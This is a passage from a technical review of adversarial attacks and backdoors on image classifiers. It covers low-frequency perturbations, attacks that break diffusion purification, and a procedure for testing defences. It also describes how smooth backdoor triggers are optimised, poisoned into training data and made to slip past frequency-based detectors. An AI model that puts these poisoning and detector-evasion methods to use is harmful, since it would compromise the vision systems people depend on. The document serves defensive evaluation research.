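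The last column shows that the loss is avoidable for corruptions. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, did well on fog and contrast without losing clean accuracy, even though the researchers had removed its brightness and contrast operations to keep the test fair. But corruptions are not computed to fool a particular model, so a good score on them is no evidence that a model resists an optimised smooth pattern.

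Heat maps also provide a crude attack. On ImageNet, adding one suitable wave with a norm of 24 reduced accuracy to below 10%, and a norm of 15.7 could reduce it to below 30%, while people could still recognise the pictures. The attack needs no gradients, so a defence can't resist it merely by making gradients hard to compute.

### Does the weakness come from the training or the dataset?

Yin and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations are not inherently high-frequency. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* goes further and attributes the frequency pattern to the dataset. The experiments, mostly on ResNet-18, restricted a PGD attack to one of 64 DCT frequencies at a time and measured accuracy. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked better against the ordinary network, while low-frequency attacks worked better against the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and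 Tiny ImageNet, the networks depended on low and middle frequencies even before adversarial training, which improved robustness across the whole spectrum.

A training experiment supports the idea that the dataset matters. Randomly deleting 90% of the content in the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet.

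The ImageNet finding conflicts with the conclusion that ImageNet defences leave low frequencies nearly unprotected, but the studies used different training methods and perturbation size limits. Sharma and colleagues attacked a network trained on perturbations transferred from other networks (ensemble adversarial training), with a limit of 16/255. The later ImageNet networks used "free" adversarial training, which trains against iterative attacks on the network itself but needs less computation than the standard method, and the limit was 4/255. The weakness probably comes from ensemble adversarial training or from large perturbations, rather than from adversarial training on ImageNet in general. Running the same low-frequency attack on both networks at several size limits would test this.

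Other work suggests that vulnerability at different frequencies may depend on the model as well as the data. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise finds that Tiny ImageNet models are much more vulnerable at low frequencies and that CIFAR models are sensitive at both ends, but also that robust models shift the perturbations towards low frequencies. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites measurements of how far an image has to move along a given frequency before the label changes. In convolutional networks, this distance is shorter at low frequencies, and adversarial training lengthens it considerably at high ones.

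The survey concludes that adversarial training makes models more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. But a longer distance at high frequencies doesn't imply a shorter one at low frequencies, so the evidence may show only that the model's weakest direction is now a smooth one. Either reading is a reason to test every adversarially trained model with a low-frequency attack, but the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to use adversarial training.

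### Training on smooth perturbations

One remedy is to include smooth perturbations in the training. Dabouei and colleagues trained a network on SmoothFool perturbations of width 1. The attack then succeeded on 11.5% of images at width 1, 42.9% at width 3, and 53.4% at width 5.

Perturbations were larger at greater widths, which explains part of this increase but probably not most of it. The attacks were not adapted to the defence, so every network presumably faced the same perturbations. From width 1 to width 5, attack success rose by 16 points against the PGD-trained network and by 42 points against the network trained on smooth patterns. Much of the second network's protection was therefore specific to the width used in its training.

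Width-5 perturbations still fooled the smooth-trained network less often than the PGD-trained one (53.4% against 72.8%), and colour shifts fooled it only about a third as often. But it became more vulnerable to DeepFool, which succeeded on 37.2% of images. Dabouei and colleagues don't report training a network on a mixture of widths, which would be the natural next experiment, or computing an attack on the smooth-trained network itself.

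Yin and colleagues showed that frequency content alone does not determine what training achieves. They trained a network on random noise with the same frequency spectrum as fog, and its accuracy on real fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lightest level and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the densest. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss but cannot ignore low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in photographs.

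*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* presents its training results as a refutation of this. The experiment used 64 networks per dataset, each trained on adversarial perturbations at a single DCT frequency and then attacked at every frequency. The networks withstood attacks at the frequency they had trained on, including low frequencies. But Yin and colleagues had also found that training on random fog noise improved robustness to individual low-frequency waves, though not to actual fog. Both sets of results agree that low-frequency training helps against the same kind of low-frequency perturbation.

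These were white-box attacks on the trained networks, so the low-frequency test was adaptive, unlike SmoothFool's. Coverage was again uneven, with training at middle or high frequencies protecting against a fairly broad range and low-frequency training protecting against a narrower one. A further experiment varied how much of the training perturbation came from the lower half of the frequencies. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a larger low-frequency share raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy, although on ImageNet robustness dropped steeply once the share reached 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose briefly as the share grew, then collapsed.

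A claim that a model trained on low-frequency attacks is robust to smooth patterns needs a test at cutoffs and widths not used in training.

### Diffusion purification

Since about 2022, much work on defences has moved to purification with diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove Gaussian noise. The defender adds noise to the suspect image to mask part of the perturbation, uses the model to remove the noise, and classifies the result.

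A linear denoiser shows why smooth perturbations could be a problem for this method. If the image has power S at some frequency and the added noise has power N, the best linear denoiser keeps a fraction S/(S + N) of any pattern at that frequency. Suppose image power falls as 1/f² and is 100 times the noise power at 4 cycles per image. The denoiser then keeps 99% of a pattern at 4 cycles, 50% at 40 cycles and 11% at 112 cycles. To halve the pattern at 4 cycles, the defender would need 100 times as much noise power, which would also remove most of the picture's detail. Diffusion models are not linear and can restore plausible detail, so this is only a rough guide.

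*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) shows the same compromise in practice. It compared two noise levels on ImageNet, and the higher one gave more robustness while the lower one gave better accuracy on clean images. A reader of any such figures has to check whether the attacker computed the perturbations through the purifier, because a noise level can look much better against an attacker who did not.

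Accurate gradients through diffusion purification are hard to compute. According to *DiffAttack* (2023, unrelated to the attack of the same name in the rater study above), the standard test suite AutoAttack fails against this defence because gradients vanish or explode over the many denoising steps, memory runs out, and the results are very random. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute much of the reported robustness to inaccurate gradients and to testing only one random purification of each image. They report that the defence collapses when both problems are corrected.

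*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) provides the most direct test with smooth perturbations. It uses an attack from *DiffBreak* that confines the perturbation to low frequencies and limits it with perceptual measures such as LPIPS instead of an Lp norm. The attack took 100 steps and averaged gradients over 20 random runs of the defence at each step. The table gives accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. For the transfer column, the attacker computed the perturbations on standard diffusion purification.

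| Defence | Direct attack | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 0.0% | |
| Standard diffusion purification | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| TARO-2-AA | 90.1% | 94.7% |

AAOpt, an earlier method by the same researchers, adjusts the image step by step instead of adding noise and denoising once. It continues until the image is natural according to the diffusion model and the removed part resembles an adversarial perturbation according to a second model trained on generated attacks. TARO-2-AA does the same but combines denoised versions at two noise levels, using the stronger level for overall structure and the weaker one for detail.

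The zeros are convincing because standard purification, with no successes on 64 images, probably has a true accuracy below 5% under this attack. The high figures are less certain. The two better defences differ by three images in 64, and the 95% confidence interval for 90.1% on a single set of that size is about 81% to 96%. Averaging over three trials reduces the effect of randomness in the defence but does less to reduce the effect of which images were chosen.

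A more serious concern is that the direct attack may have been too weak. It lowered TARO-2-AA's accuracy by only about five points more than perturbations made for a different purifier. An attack computed on the defence itself should normally have a large advantage, unless the defence is very robust or its gradients are of little use. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that attacks which ignore parts of the gradient through the optimisation can severely inflate robustness, so they also tested their method on 128 images with a version of AutoAttack that runs through the full optimisation. TARO-2-AA scored 87.5% in this test. TARO-2, the version without the second model, scored 71.1%, although it had reached 88.3% in the main test with approximate gradients.

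TARO-2 also did poorly under an L2 limit of 0.5, at 69.2%. Wesego and Rooshenas connect this with smoother, more widely spread distortions, though an L2 limit does not by itself make a perturbation smooth. Their low-frequency test could have shown whether smoothness was the cause, but it covers only the version with the second model. It also leaves out adversarially trained networks. The paper lists three of these with about 65% to 66% robust accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, but gives no indication of how they would perform against the attack that reduced standard purification to zero.

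Researchers have tested other recent purifiers with adaptive attacks that are not restricted by frequency. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports tests on 512 images with PGD, AutoAttack and BPDA, which approximates the parts of the gradient that are hard to compute. All three attacks average over the defence's randomness, which makes the evaluation fairly demanding, but none specifically searches low frequencies. Because this defence is designed around frequency, it would be a good candidate for a low-frequency adaptive attack.

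### A test procedure

The procedure below is for a tester who has the whole system, including any purifier, and wants to know how often an attacker can succeed with perturbations within a stated size limit.

1. **Fix the images and measure clean accuracy.** Run unaltered images through the complete defence. At accuracies near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points with 64 images, 4 with 512 and 3 with 1,000. Purification is expensive to attack, and *Keep It Real* reports two days on two A100 processors for an attack on a weakened purifier with nine denoising steps, started from 64 correctly classified images. If cost forces a small sample, the report should give the interval and avoid ranking defences that differ by a few images.

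2. **Run a strong unconstrained attack.** Use an iterative attack with several random starts, and more than one loss function if possible. Then raise the size limit until the success rate approaches 100%. If it levels off well below that, the attack or its gradients are probably faulty, since a large enough change could replace the image altogether.

3. **Sweep the cutoff frequency.** Repeat the attack with the perturbation confined to the lowest 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the DCT frequencies in each direction. For a 224-pixel image that means 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7. Give each cutoff as many steps and restarts as the unconstrained attack. A single cutoff is not enough, because a defence trained at one level of smoothness can fail at the next. Masks with equal numbers of high or random frequencies are necessary only if the report is going to claim that low frequency itself caused the failures.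 Single waves from a Fourier heat map make a cheap extra check that doesn't depend on gradients.

4. **Match the size.** Compare attacks at the same L-infinity limit, and again at the same L2 norm, because a smooth pattern usually has more energy than noise with the same peak. Measure the size after the final filtering and rounding. For an attack without a set limit, such as SmoothFool, plot the success rate against the norm, and count only perturbations below the limit.

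5. **Match the visibility.** If the claim concerns attacks that go unnoticed, repeat the comparison at equal visibility to human raters, and report the result beside the one at equal norm.

6. **Attack the whole defence.** Compute gradients through every step, including the inner loop of a purifier that optimises the image. For a random defence, average the gradient over many runs. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, caution that this averaging can itself weaken an attack, so it should not be the only method. Perturbations transferred from an undefended model, or from a simpler purifier, are a useful check. If they succeed as often as the direct attack, the direct attack needs work.

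7. **Resubmit to random defences.** An attacker can send the same image again and hope for a luckier draw. If a perturbation succeeds 10% of the time, ten attempts succeed at least once with a probability of 65%. Wang and colleagues point out that a single evaluation per image underestimates this risk. The tester should choose a number of attempts beforehand, use fresh random draws for the final count, and submit clean images equally often, because a purifier sometimes spoils those too.

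8. **Take the worst result for each image.** An image counts as robust only if the system classifies it correctly when clean and under every attack, cutoff and restart within the size limit. Suppose the system classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly. The unconstrained attack fools it on 400 of these and the low-frequency attacks on 350, of which 150 are new. Separate reports would give robust accuracies of 50% and 55%, but the correct figure is 35%. Before publishing the number, the tester should also restart the unconstrained attack from the smooth perturbations, as recommended earlier.

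## How backdoor triggers are made smooth

The tests described so far assume that nobody has tampered with the model. With a backdoor, the attacker has already influenced the training. The model has to learn the smooth trigger during that training, and the trigger has to work on nearly every image that carries it, not just on one.

To learn the trigger, the model has to tell triggered images from clean ones. Photographs differ from one another mostly in their low frequencies, so a faint smooth trigger can pass for ordinary variation. Suppose a trigger adds aₖ to the coefficient of frequency k, and this coefficient varies between images with power Sₖ. If the coefficients vary independently, the best linear detector separates triggered from clean images by

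√(Σ aₖ² / Sₖ)

standard deviations. Image power falls roughly as 1/f², so a wave with 2 cycles across the image needs eight times the amplitude of one with 16 cycles to stand out equally.

Rao, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*, found a similar difference in networks, which are not linear detectors, when they used fixed random noise as a trigger. Low-frequency noise had to change each coefficient about 13 times as much as high-frequency noise did, and even then it succeeded less often. If the two bands had the same boundary as in a related experiment in the paper, the high band held about four times as many coefficients, and the ratio of L2 norms would be closer to seven.

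### Two nested problems

Zeng and colleagues describe the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over δ: Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ, t; θₚ) + λ Ω(δ; g)

where θₚ minimises over θ: Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + Σⱼ L(xⱼ + δ, t; θ)

Here δ is the trigger, t the target label, L the classification loss and Ω the roughness measure from SmoothFool with low-pass filter g. The inner problem is the victim's training, which finds the parameters θₚ that fit clean images xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ and poisoned images xⱼ + δ with the target label. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses a trigger that is smooth and works on the resulting model.

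Each candidate trigger produces a different poisoned model, so evaluating one exactly would require fully training a network. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by searching for a smooth pattern that makes a fixed network, trained on clean data, misclassify many images. They then poison a training set with the pattern and train a new model on it. The search therefore doesn't measure how well a model can learn the trigger.

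### Filtering every update

Zeng and colleagues found that they could not make the trigger meet a smoothness constraint just by continuing the search, because following the network's gradients produced sharp local spikes that easily exceeded the constraint. A roughness penalty might fail for the same reason, but they give no results for directly minimising the search objective plus the penalty.

This version of the method instead filters each image's gradient before adding it to the trigger. Because filtering is linear, the sum of the filtered gradients equals the filtered sum, so the trigger stays smooth however many images contribute. Gradient components that differ from image to image partly cancel, while those that many images share add up. λ now sets the strength of the trigger rather than the penalty on roughness.

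### What rescaling does to the image

Adding a trigger can push pixels out of the valid range. Zeng and colleagues avoid clipping and use a min-max scaler, which stretches or compresses the values to run from 0 to 1:

M(z) = (z − min z) / (max z − min z)

They argue that this preserves the relative differences between pixels better than clipping does. But if the scaler works on each image separately, it alters every pixel. Suppose the values of a picture with the trigger r added run from 0.1 to 0.85. The scaler subtracts 0.1 and divides by 0.75, so the total change from the original picture x is

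x/3 + (4/3)λr − 0.13

The first term is a faint copy of the picture, including its edges and fine detail. The change to the image can therefore be much rougher than the trigger pattern, so a tester should measure roughness on the difference between the final image and the original.

Rescaling may give the model a second cue, because every triggered image then spans the full range and many clean images do not. Rescaling clean images without adding a trigger would show whether the model responds to the rescaling alone.

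### Why the search picks the target label

The search begins with a random target label. After each pass over the images, it counts the wrong labels that the clean network assigns to triggered images, and the most common one becomes the new target. Zeng and colleagues update the target this way because universal perturbations tend to push images towards a few dominant labels, and a trigger that already pushes images towards its target should make a stronger backdoor.

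In return, the attacker gives up the freedom to choose the label. Someone who wants a detector to read stop signs as speed-limit signs would have to hope that the speed-limit label is dominant. Training could still attach a different label to the pattern, but the model might then have to unlearn the pattern's existing effect.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs

Zeng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a small convolutional network. For comparison, they made simpler triggers by passing random patches and natural images through the low-pass filter.

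| Training data | Success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | | 85.50% |
| With the optimised smooth trigger | 97.25% | 84.54% |
| With simply filtered patterns, average of five | 75.54% | 76.29% |

On the GTSRB traffic signs, the optimised trigger reached 97.86% at the same poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was 97.42%, against 97.45% without poisoning.

The filtered patterns may have done badly because they were faint. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel reduces white noise to about 28% of its amplitude, and Zeng and colleagues do not say whether they restored it. The nine-point drop in clean accuracy fits this explanation. If a model can't recognise the trigger, the poisoned images are just mislabelled images, which harm its training. These models also took longer to converge. The comparison shows that the optimised trigger was easier to learn than these five patterns,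 but a stronger simple pattern might have worked as well.

### Smooth pattern or universal perturbation?

The search looks for a pattern that already fools a clean network, so the result is a smooth universal perturbation. Its success as a trigger could come from its smoothness, its existing effect on a clean network, or its strength.

Zeng and colleagues observed that the success rate reached about 95% within one epoch (a single pass through the training data), when training accuracy was still below 30%. They conclude that the trigger contains features that are easy to learn. This is plausible, but a network that gave every image the target label would have a success rate of 100% and a training accuracy of about 19%, because 10% of the images are poisoned and a tenth of the rest belong to the target class. The early success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of clean images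 that receive the target label at the same stage.

Four controls would help to separate the explanations:

| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The trigger on separately trained clean networks | How often it succeeds without a backdoor |
| An optimised trigger of equal L2 norm, made without the filter | Whether smoothness contributes anything |
| The negated trigger, −r, in both training and testing | Whether an equally smooth and strong pattern works without the push towards the target |
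| The same trigger with a different target label | Whether the backdoor depends on the dominant label |

The trigger's success rate on clean networks is the most important comparison. If the trigger already fools clean networks on 60% of images, the backdoor accounts for only about 37 of the 97 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues report neither this rate nor the result for an unfiltered optimised trigger.

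*LADDER* provides some evidence on the second control, using a different kind of search. It looked for triggers in the low, middle and high frequencies and in the whole spectrum, with otherwise identical settings. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, success rates before any image processing were 99.95% for low-frequency triggers, 99.49% for middle, 99.99% for high and 99.94% for the whole spectrum. Triggers can therefore work whether or not they are smooth. Because all four rates are so close to 100%, the test can't show which kind would keep working at a lower strength or poisoning rate. The low-frequency trigger's clear advantage was that it survived blur and compression.

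### Sine waves and gentle warps

Some triggers are smooth by construction, so they need no search. SIG, an attack from 2019, adds a sine wave that appears as a slight variation in the background. *LADDER* tested SIG on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, and the attack succeeded on 99.98% of images, so a simple smooth pattern can work as a trigger. But this wave was strong, with an L2 norm of 3.03, which corresponds to an amplitude of about 20 grey levels.

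Whether a sine wave counts as smooth depends on the image size. Six cycles have a period of 37 pixels across a 224-pixel photograph, but about 5 pixels across a CIFAR-10 image. With the three-pixel kernel used earlier, the normalised roughness is 0.00005 for the photograph and 0.095 for the CIFAR-10 image.

WaNet, published in 2021, distorts the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. Neighbouring pixels move by similar amounts, so the distortion is smooth, but the resulting change in pixel values usually isn't. Moving a point by a small displacement u changes its value by approximately

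u · ∇x

where ∇x is the local slope of the image. The change is largest at edges and close to zero in flat areas. Taking the slope multiplies the power at frequency f by f², which cancels the usual 1/f² decline in photographs. A gentle warp should therefore produce a change with a spectrum roughly like that of white noise.

Rao and colleagues got results consistent with this when they separated WaNet's changes by frequency and trained models on each part. The middle and high frequencies produced a working backdoor, but the models could not reliably learn the low-frequency part. WaNet is therefore a poor choice for testing whether a defence resists slowly varying changes in brightness or colour.

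### Removing fine detail

*Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a low-pass filter to remove everything above a chosen frequency, making the absence of fine detail the trigger. As with AdvDrop, the image becomes smoother, but the perturbation itself is rough.

With only 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack reached these results:

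| Dataset | Success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.78% | 99.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.10% | 87.74% |
| GTSRB | 98.27% | 98.47% |
| CelebA (faces) | 99.62% | 77.92% |

Images filtered slightly more or less than the poisoned ones also set off the backdoor. To prevent this, Liu, Wang and colleagues added correctly labeled training images filtered at nearby strengths, which slightly lowered the success rate at the intended strength.

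Blurring inputs as a defense could therefore activate a backdoor instead of removing it. An out-of-focus photograph might also set it off by accident. Defenders can check for this by filtering clean test images at many closely spaced strengths and looking for a sudden rise in how often the model predicts one label. Testing only widely spaced strengths could miss a backdoor that responds to a narrow range.

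### Searching for a few low frequencies

Qiao and colleagues and *LADDER* return to adding a smooth pattern, but search for it without gradients. Both change a few DCT coefficients in each colour channel and test candidate triggers by briefly training a substitute model on poisoned images. Unlike the search by Zeng and colleagues, this training approximately solves the inner problem of whether a model will learn the trigger.

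Qiao and colleagues minimise the sum of the backdoor loss and the trigger's size using simulated annealing, which tries random changes in search of a better solution. *LADDER* keeps a population of triggers, recombines and mutates them, and selects at once for a working backdoor, a small L2 norm and frequencies close to zero. It describes the small norm as hiding the trigger in both the pixels and the spectrum. As the paper acknowledges, the DCT preserves the L2 norm, so a single limit applies to both.

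"Low-frequency" is also a loose description. Both searches allow about 18.3% of the DCT coefficients, or roughly the 14 lowest frequencies in each direction of a 32-pixel image. The highest of these repeats about every 5 pixels. *LADDER*'s third goal favours lower frequencies within this range, but the search by Qiao and colleagues does not.

The attacker can choose the target label freely. In *LADDER*'s tests on CIFAR-10, triggers for cat, dog and horse each succeeded on more than 99% of images. The substitute models had a different architecture from the attacked ones, so keeping a model's architecture secret gives little protection.

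### Hiding a trigger in both pixels and spectrum

In *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) object that the trigger of Zeng and colleagues is inconspicuous in the spectrum but visible in the image. Their attack, DUBA, inserts the fine detail of another picture and is designed to hide it in both the spectrum and the image. One step combines the altered image's Fourier phases, which carry much of its structure, with the original image's amplitudes. Another blends the altered and original images after applying the DCT twice.

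Gao and colleagues recognise that blending after one DCT is the same as blending the pixels directly, because the transform is linear. They expect two transforms to mix the images more deeply, but two linear steps are still linear. If each blend gives the altered image a weight of λ, the final result is

λ² · altered image + (1 − λ²) · original image

This step makes the trigger fainter without changing its shape, so its normalised roughness stays the same. The experiment that varied λ therefore tested the trigger's strength rather than its smoothness. At a quarter of its original strength, the trigger still succeeded on 95.42% of images, and at 4% strength it succeeded on 52.36%.

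DUBA also uses a weaker trigger in training than in the attack, so a defender who finds nothing suspicious in the training images can't assume the trigger will be as faint in the attack.

Rao and colleagues propose a trigger based on "low-frequency semantic information". It is also not smooth, because they take the low-frequency coefficients of an image from the target class and insert them at middle and high frequencies of other images. The attack succeeded on all or nearly all images from CIFAR-10, MNIST and CelebA.

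### Comparing the triggers

*LADDER* reran several earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same network and a 5% poisoning rate. The clean model was 93.14% accurate. FIBA, from 2022, mixes low-frequency amplitudes from another image into the picture. FTrojan is a rough trigger, included for comparison.

| Trigger | Main constraint or method | L2 norm | Success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
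| SIG | Sine wave | 3.03 | 99.98% | 92.14% |
| WaNet | Smooth displacement of pixels | 1.94 | 99.94% | 92.31% |
| FIBA | Low-frequency amplitudes | 1.84 | 97.60% | 91.13% |
| DUBA | Fine detail hidden in pixels and spectrum | 1.96 | 99.99% | 91.97% |
| FTrojan | Fixed middle and high frequencies | 0.49 | 99.82% | 92.53% |
| *LADDER* | Few low frequencies, small norm | 0.32 | 99.99% | 92.82% |

The attacks have similar success rates, but their triggers differ widely in size. *LADDER*'s trigger has about a tenth of the sine wave's norm, a root-mean-square change of only 1.5 grey levels. This weakens the case that low-frequency triggers must be strong. Random low-frequency noise may need to be strong, but a search can find much weaker patterns that a model still learns.

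Small differences in clean accuracy mean little. On CelebA, *LADDER*'s backdoored model scored 79.57% and the clean model 79.20%, a difference probably due to chance variation between training runs.

Results for rerun attacks should also be treated with caution. Qiao and colleagues report a success rate of 68.83% for FIBA on CIFAR-10, while *LADDER*, by largely the same researchers, reports 97.60%. Both papers give the same clean accuracy of 91.13% and the same poisoning rate, so one of the success rates may be an error. Gao and colleagues measured about 99% on three other networks. Whether another attack appears to outperform FIBA could therefore depend on which figure it is compared with.

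### The effect of the poisoning rate

The trigger of Zeng and colleagues reached 97.25% with 10% of the training images poisoned. The attack that removes fine detail reached 97.10% with 1% poisoned, but the two studies used different networks. Qiao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images for the results given earlier. They also tested rates from 0.1% to 10% and describe their attack as robust to the poisoning rate.

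*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, treats it as common knowledge that poisoning more of the training data can raise an attack's success rate. More poisoning can also make a model fit clean data less well. In one of its experiments, a backdoored model correctly classified 99% of a set of clean images at a 5% poisoning rate but 92% at 10%. Comparing one trigger at 10% with another at 1% therefore mixes the effects of the pattern and the poisoning rate.

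A difference between smooth and rough triggers is also most likely to show at low poisoning rates. The rough checkerboard trigger described earlier needed only 20 altered training images, or 0.04% of the CIFAR-10 training set. A fair test would train models with smooth and rough triggers of equal L2 norm at several poisoning rates, from a few dozen images upwards, and repeat each training run. It would also need to treat labels the same way in every run, because the checkerboard attack kept the correct labels and the other attacks compared here changed them.

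## Detecting triggers from the frequency spectrum

A defender who does not know which trigger to expect can still screen images before training or at inference. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that does this using the DCT of each image, then designed a smooth trigger to avoid the high-frequency traces the detector relies on. Their results show how well this method detects ordinary triggers and how much a smooth trigger weakens it.

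### Why ordinary triggers leave high-frequency traces

Describing a pattern confined to a few pixels takes many frequencies, and a single bright pixel spreads its energy over the whole spectrum. The DCT is linear, so pasting a patch onto a picture adds the patch's spectrum to the picture's. Photographs have the least energy at the highest frequencies, so the addition stands out most there. Zeng and colleagues give this explanation for the traces left by small pasted triggers, such as the BadNets square.

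Triggers that cover much of the image can also leave high-frequency traces. A watermark has thin lines whose values are unrelated to the pixels around them, and the invisible noise patterns that some attacks compute under an L2 limit are rough. Triggers made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), such as an artificial smile added to a face, leave traces because the generator builds a large image by repeatedly enlarging a small one, which creates regular high-frequency patterns.

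Blending fades an unrelated picture into the image. Zeng and colleagues argue that mixing unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more, but this is doubtful for two ordinary photographs. If the original gets a weight of 0.8 and an unrelated picture with the same average spectrum gets 0.2, the average power at every frequency falls to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 of its former value, so the spectrum keeps its shape. Their test used a Hello Kitty cartoon, whose hard outlines are a more likely source of the trace in the spectrum.

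### Training on imitation triggers

The detector learns from clean images and altered copies of them. Zeng and colleagues altered each copy in one of five ways: a white rectangle of random size and position, a coloured rectangle, Gaussian noise, a random shadow, or a faint blend with another picture. They computed the DCT of every image and trained a classifier to separate the clean ones from the altered ones. For CIFAR-10, they used 50,000 images of each kind.

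The method was tested on CIFAR-10, the GTSRB traffic signs and PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces. Half the images in each test set contained triggers. The average detection rate over 20 combinations of trigger and dataset was 98.50%, and the lowest was 90.50%, for BadNets on CIFAR-10.

No test trigger appeared in the training data, although the training data did include random white rectangles, which closely resemble the white BadNets square. Zeng and colleagues also chose the size of the CIFAR-10 detector by its results on the test triggers. It detected 77.33% of BadNets images with five convolutional layers and 90.50% with six, but accuracy on the training data was almost identical, at 98.58% and 98.64%. A defender without real triggers to test on would have had little reason to prefer the larger network, so 90.50% is probably optimistic for an unknown trigger.

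### Working out the false positives

Zeng and colleagues report accuracy and detection rate but not the false-positive rate. It can be recovered because the test sets are balanced. Accuracy is then the average of the detection rate and the true-negative rate, which is the share of clean images that pass:

true-negative rate = 2 × accuracy − detection rate

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.10% and the true-positive rate was 90.50%. Half the test images were clean, so the true-negative rate is 2 × 94.10 − 90.50 = 97.70% and the false-positive rate is 2.3%. The other six triggers on CIFAR-10 also give 2.3%, which is expected if every test used the same clean images.

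On GTSRB, the false-positive rate was 12.1%. On PubFig, it was about 1.4% for five triggers but 12.1% for the GAN-generated one. The 93.96% accuracy reported for that trigger is also reported for two of the triggers on GTSRB, so it may be a copying error.

The same formula helps compare detection from frequencies with detection from pixels. A detector trained on pixels found, on average, only 26% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 36% on GTSRB. On PubFig it found 79%, but it also flagged about 67% of the clean images, so the higher detection rate was of little use. Zeng and colleagues also attribute the increase to more false positives.

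The PubFig comparison needs some care because the frequency detector there was a linear model. Anything a linear model can compute from plain DCT coefficients, it can also compute from the pixels. If both detectors were linear, the DCT added no information but either made training easier or came with a nonlinear step, such as taking the size of each coefficient.

### How often an alarm is right

Half of the images in these tests carry a trigger, far more than would be normal in practice. If 100 of 10,000 incoming images carried one, the detector, with the BadNets figures, would flag about 90 of them and about 228 of the 9,900 clean images. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, would be only 28%. If one image in 1,000 carried a trigger, precision would fall to about 4%.

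If 1% of images contain triggers and the detection rate stays the same, reaching 90% precision would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. A stricter threshold might achieve this, but the detector would then miss more triggers. Zeng and colleagues report only one operating point, so we can't tell how many more.

False alarms matter less when the defender is cleaning a training set. If 10% of the training images are poisoned, the same detector has a precision of about 81%, and each false alarm removes only one clean image from the set. At inference, a false alarm may mean rejecting a legitimate user's picture or stopping a system for no reason.

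### Moving the detector to new images

Zeng and colleagues also tested detectors on datasets other than the one used for training, including TSRD, a collection of Chinese traffic signs. For some tests, they first tuned the detector on 100 clean and 100 altered images from the new dataset. The table gives the average detection rate over the triggers tested, the false-positive rate from the formula above, and the precision if 1% of images carry a trigger.

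| Trained on | Tested on | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 2.3% | 30% |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 98.1% | 12.1% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 99.2% | 63% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, tuned | GTSRB | 91.2% | 17% | 5% |
| GTSRB | TSRD | 93.4% | 71% | 1.3% |
| GTSRB, tuned | TSRD | 97.1% | 33% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | 95.7% | 76% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, tuned | TSRD | 92.9% | 25% | 4% |
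| Both | TSRD | 94.0% | 61% | 1.5% |
| Both, tuned | TSRD | 96.8% | 29% | 3% |

Without tuning, the detector flags most clean images as triggered, so its high detection rates overstate how well it transfers. Traffic-sign photographs have a different spectrum from CIFAR-10 pictures, and that difference seems to cause the false positives. One of the accuracies for the tuned CIFAR-10 detector on GTSRB implies a false-positive rate of 9% instead of 17%, which may be another error.

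Tuning removes many of the false alarms, though far from all, and it can also lower the detection rate. After tuning on GTSRB, the CIFAR-10 detector's detection rate for the blended trigger fell from 96.18% to 45.67%.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that defenders who lack the original training data can rely on large public datasets, and suggest that more training data improves transfer. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Combining CIFAR-10 and GTSRB lowered the false-positive rate on TSRD before tuning, but after tuning, the combined detector had more false positives than the one trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

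### What happens with smooth triggers

Zeng and colleagues test smoothness most directly in the paper's appendix, where they apply the unmodified GTSRB detector to their optimised smooth trigger. It detected 55.31% of triggered images, compared with at least 92.55% for every ordinary trigger on that dataset. The attack's success rate fell from 97.86% to 40.97% when the detector rejected the images it flagged. They give no such figure for CIFAR-10.

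The detector still did better than chance. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, was 0.664. On a balanced test, this implies a false-positive rate of about 11%, so the detector flagged triggered images about five times as often as clean ones. The attack's rescaling step may explain this difference, because it also strengthens the picture's own fine detail.

Training on smooth patterns helped, but how well the detector generalised depended on the pattern. On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues first tuned the detector on one simple pattern passed through a low-pass filter. It recognised that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but failed on other filtered patterns and on the optimised smooth trigger. They then tuned it on the optimised trigger, using 10,000 clean and 10,000 triggered images. It recognised this trigger with 82.49% accuracy and detected filtered patterns it had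 not been trained on at an average rate of 89.37%.

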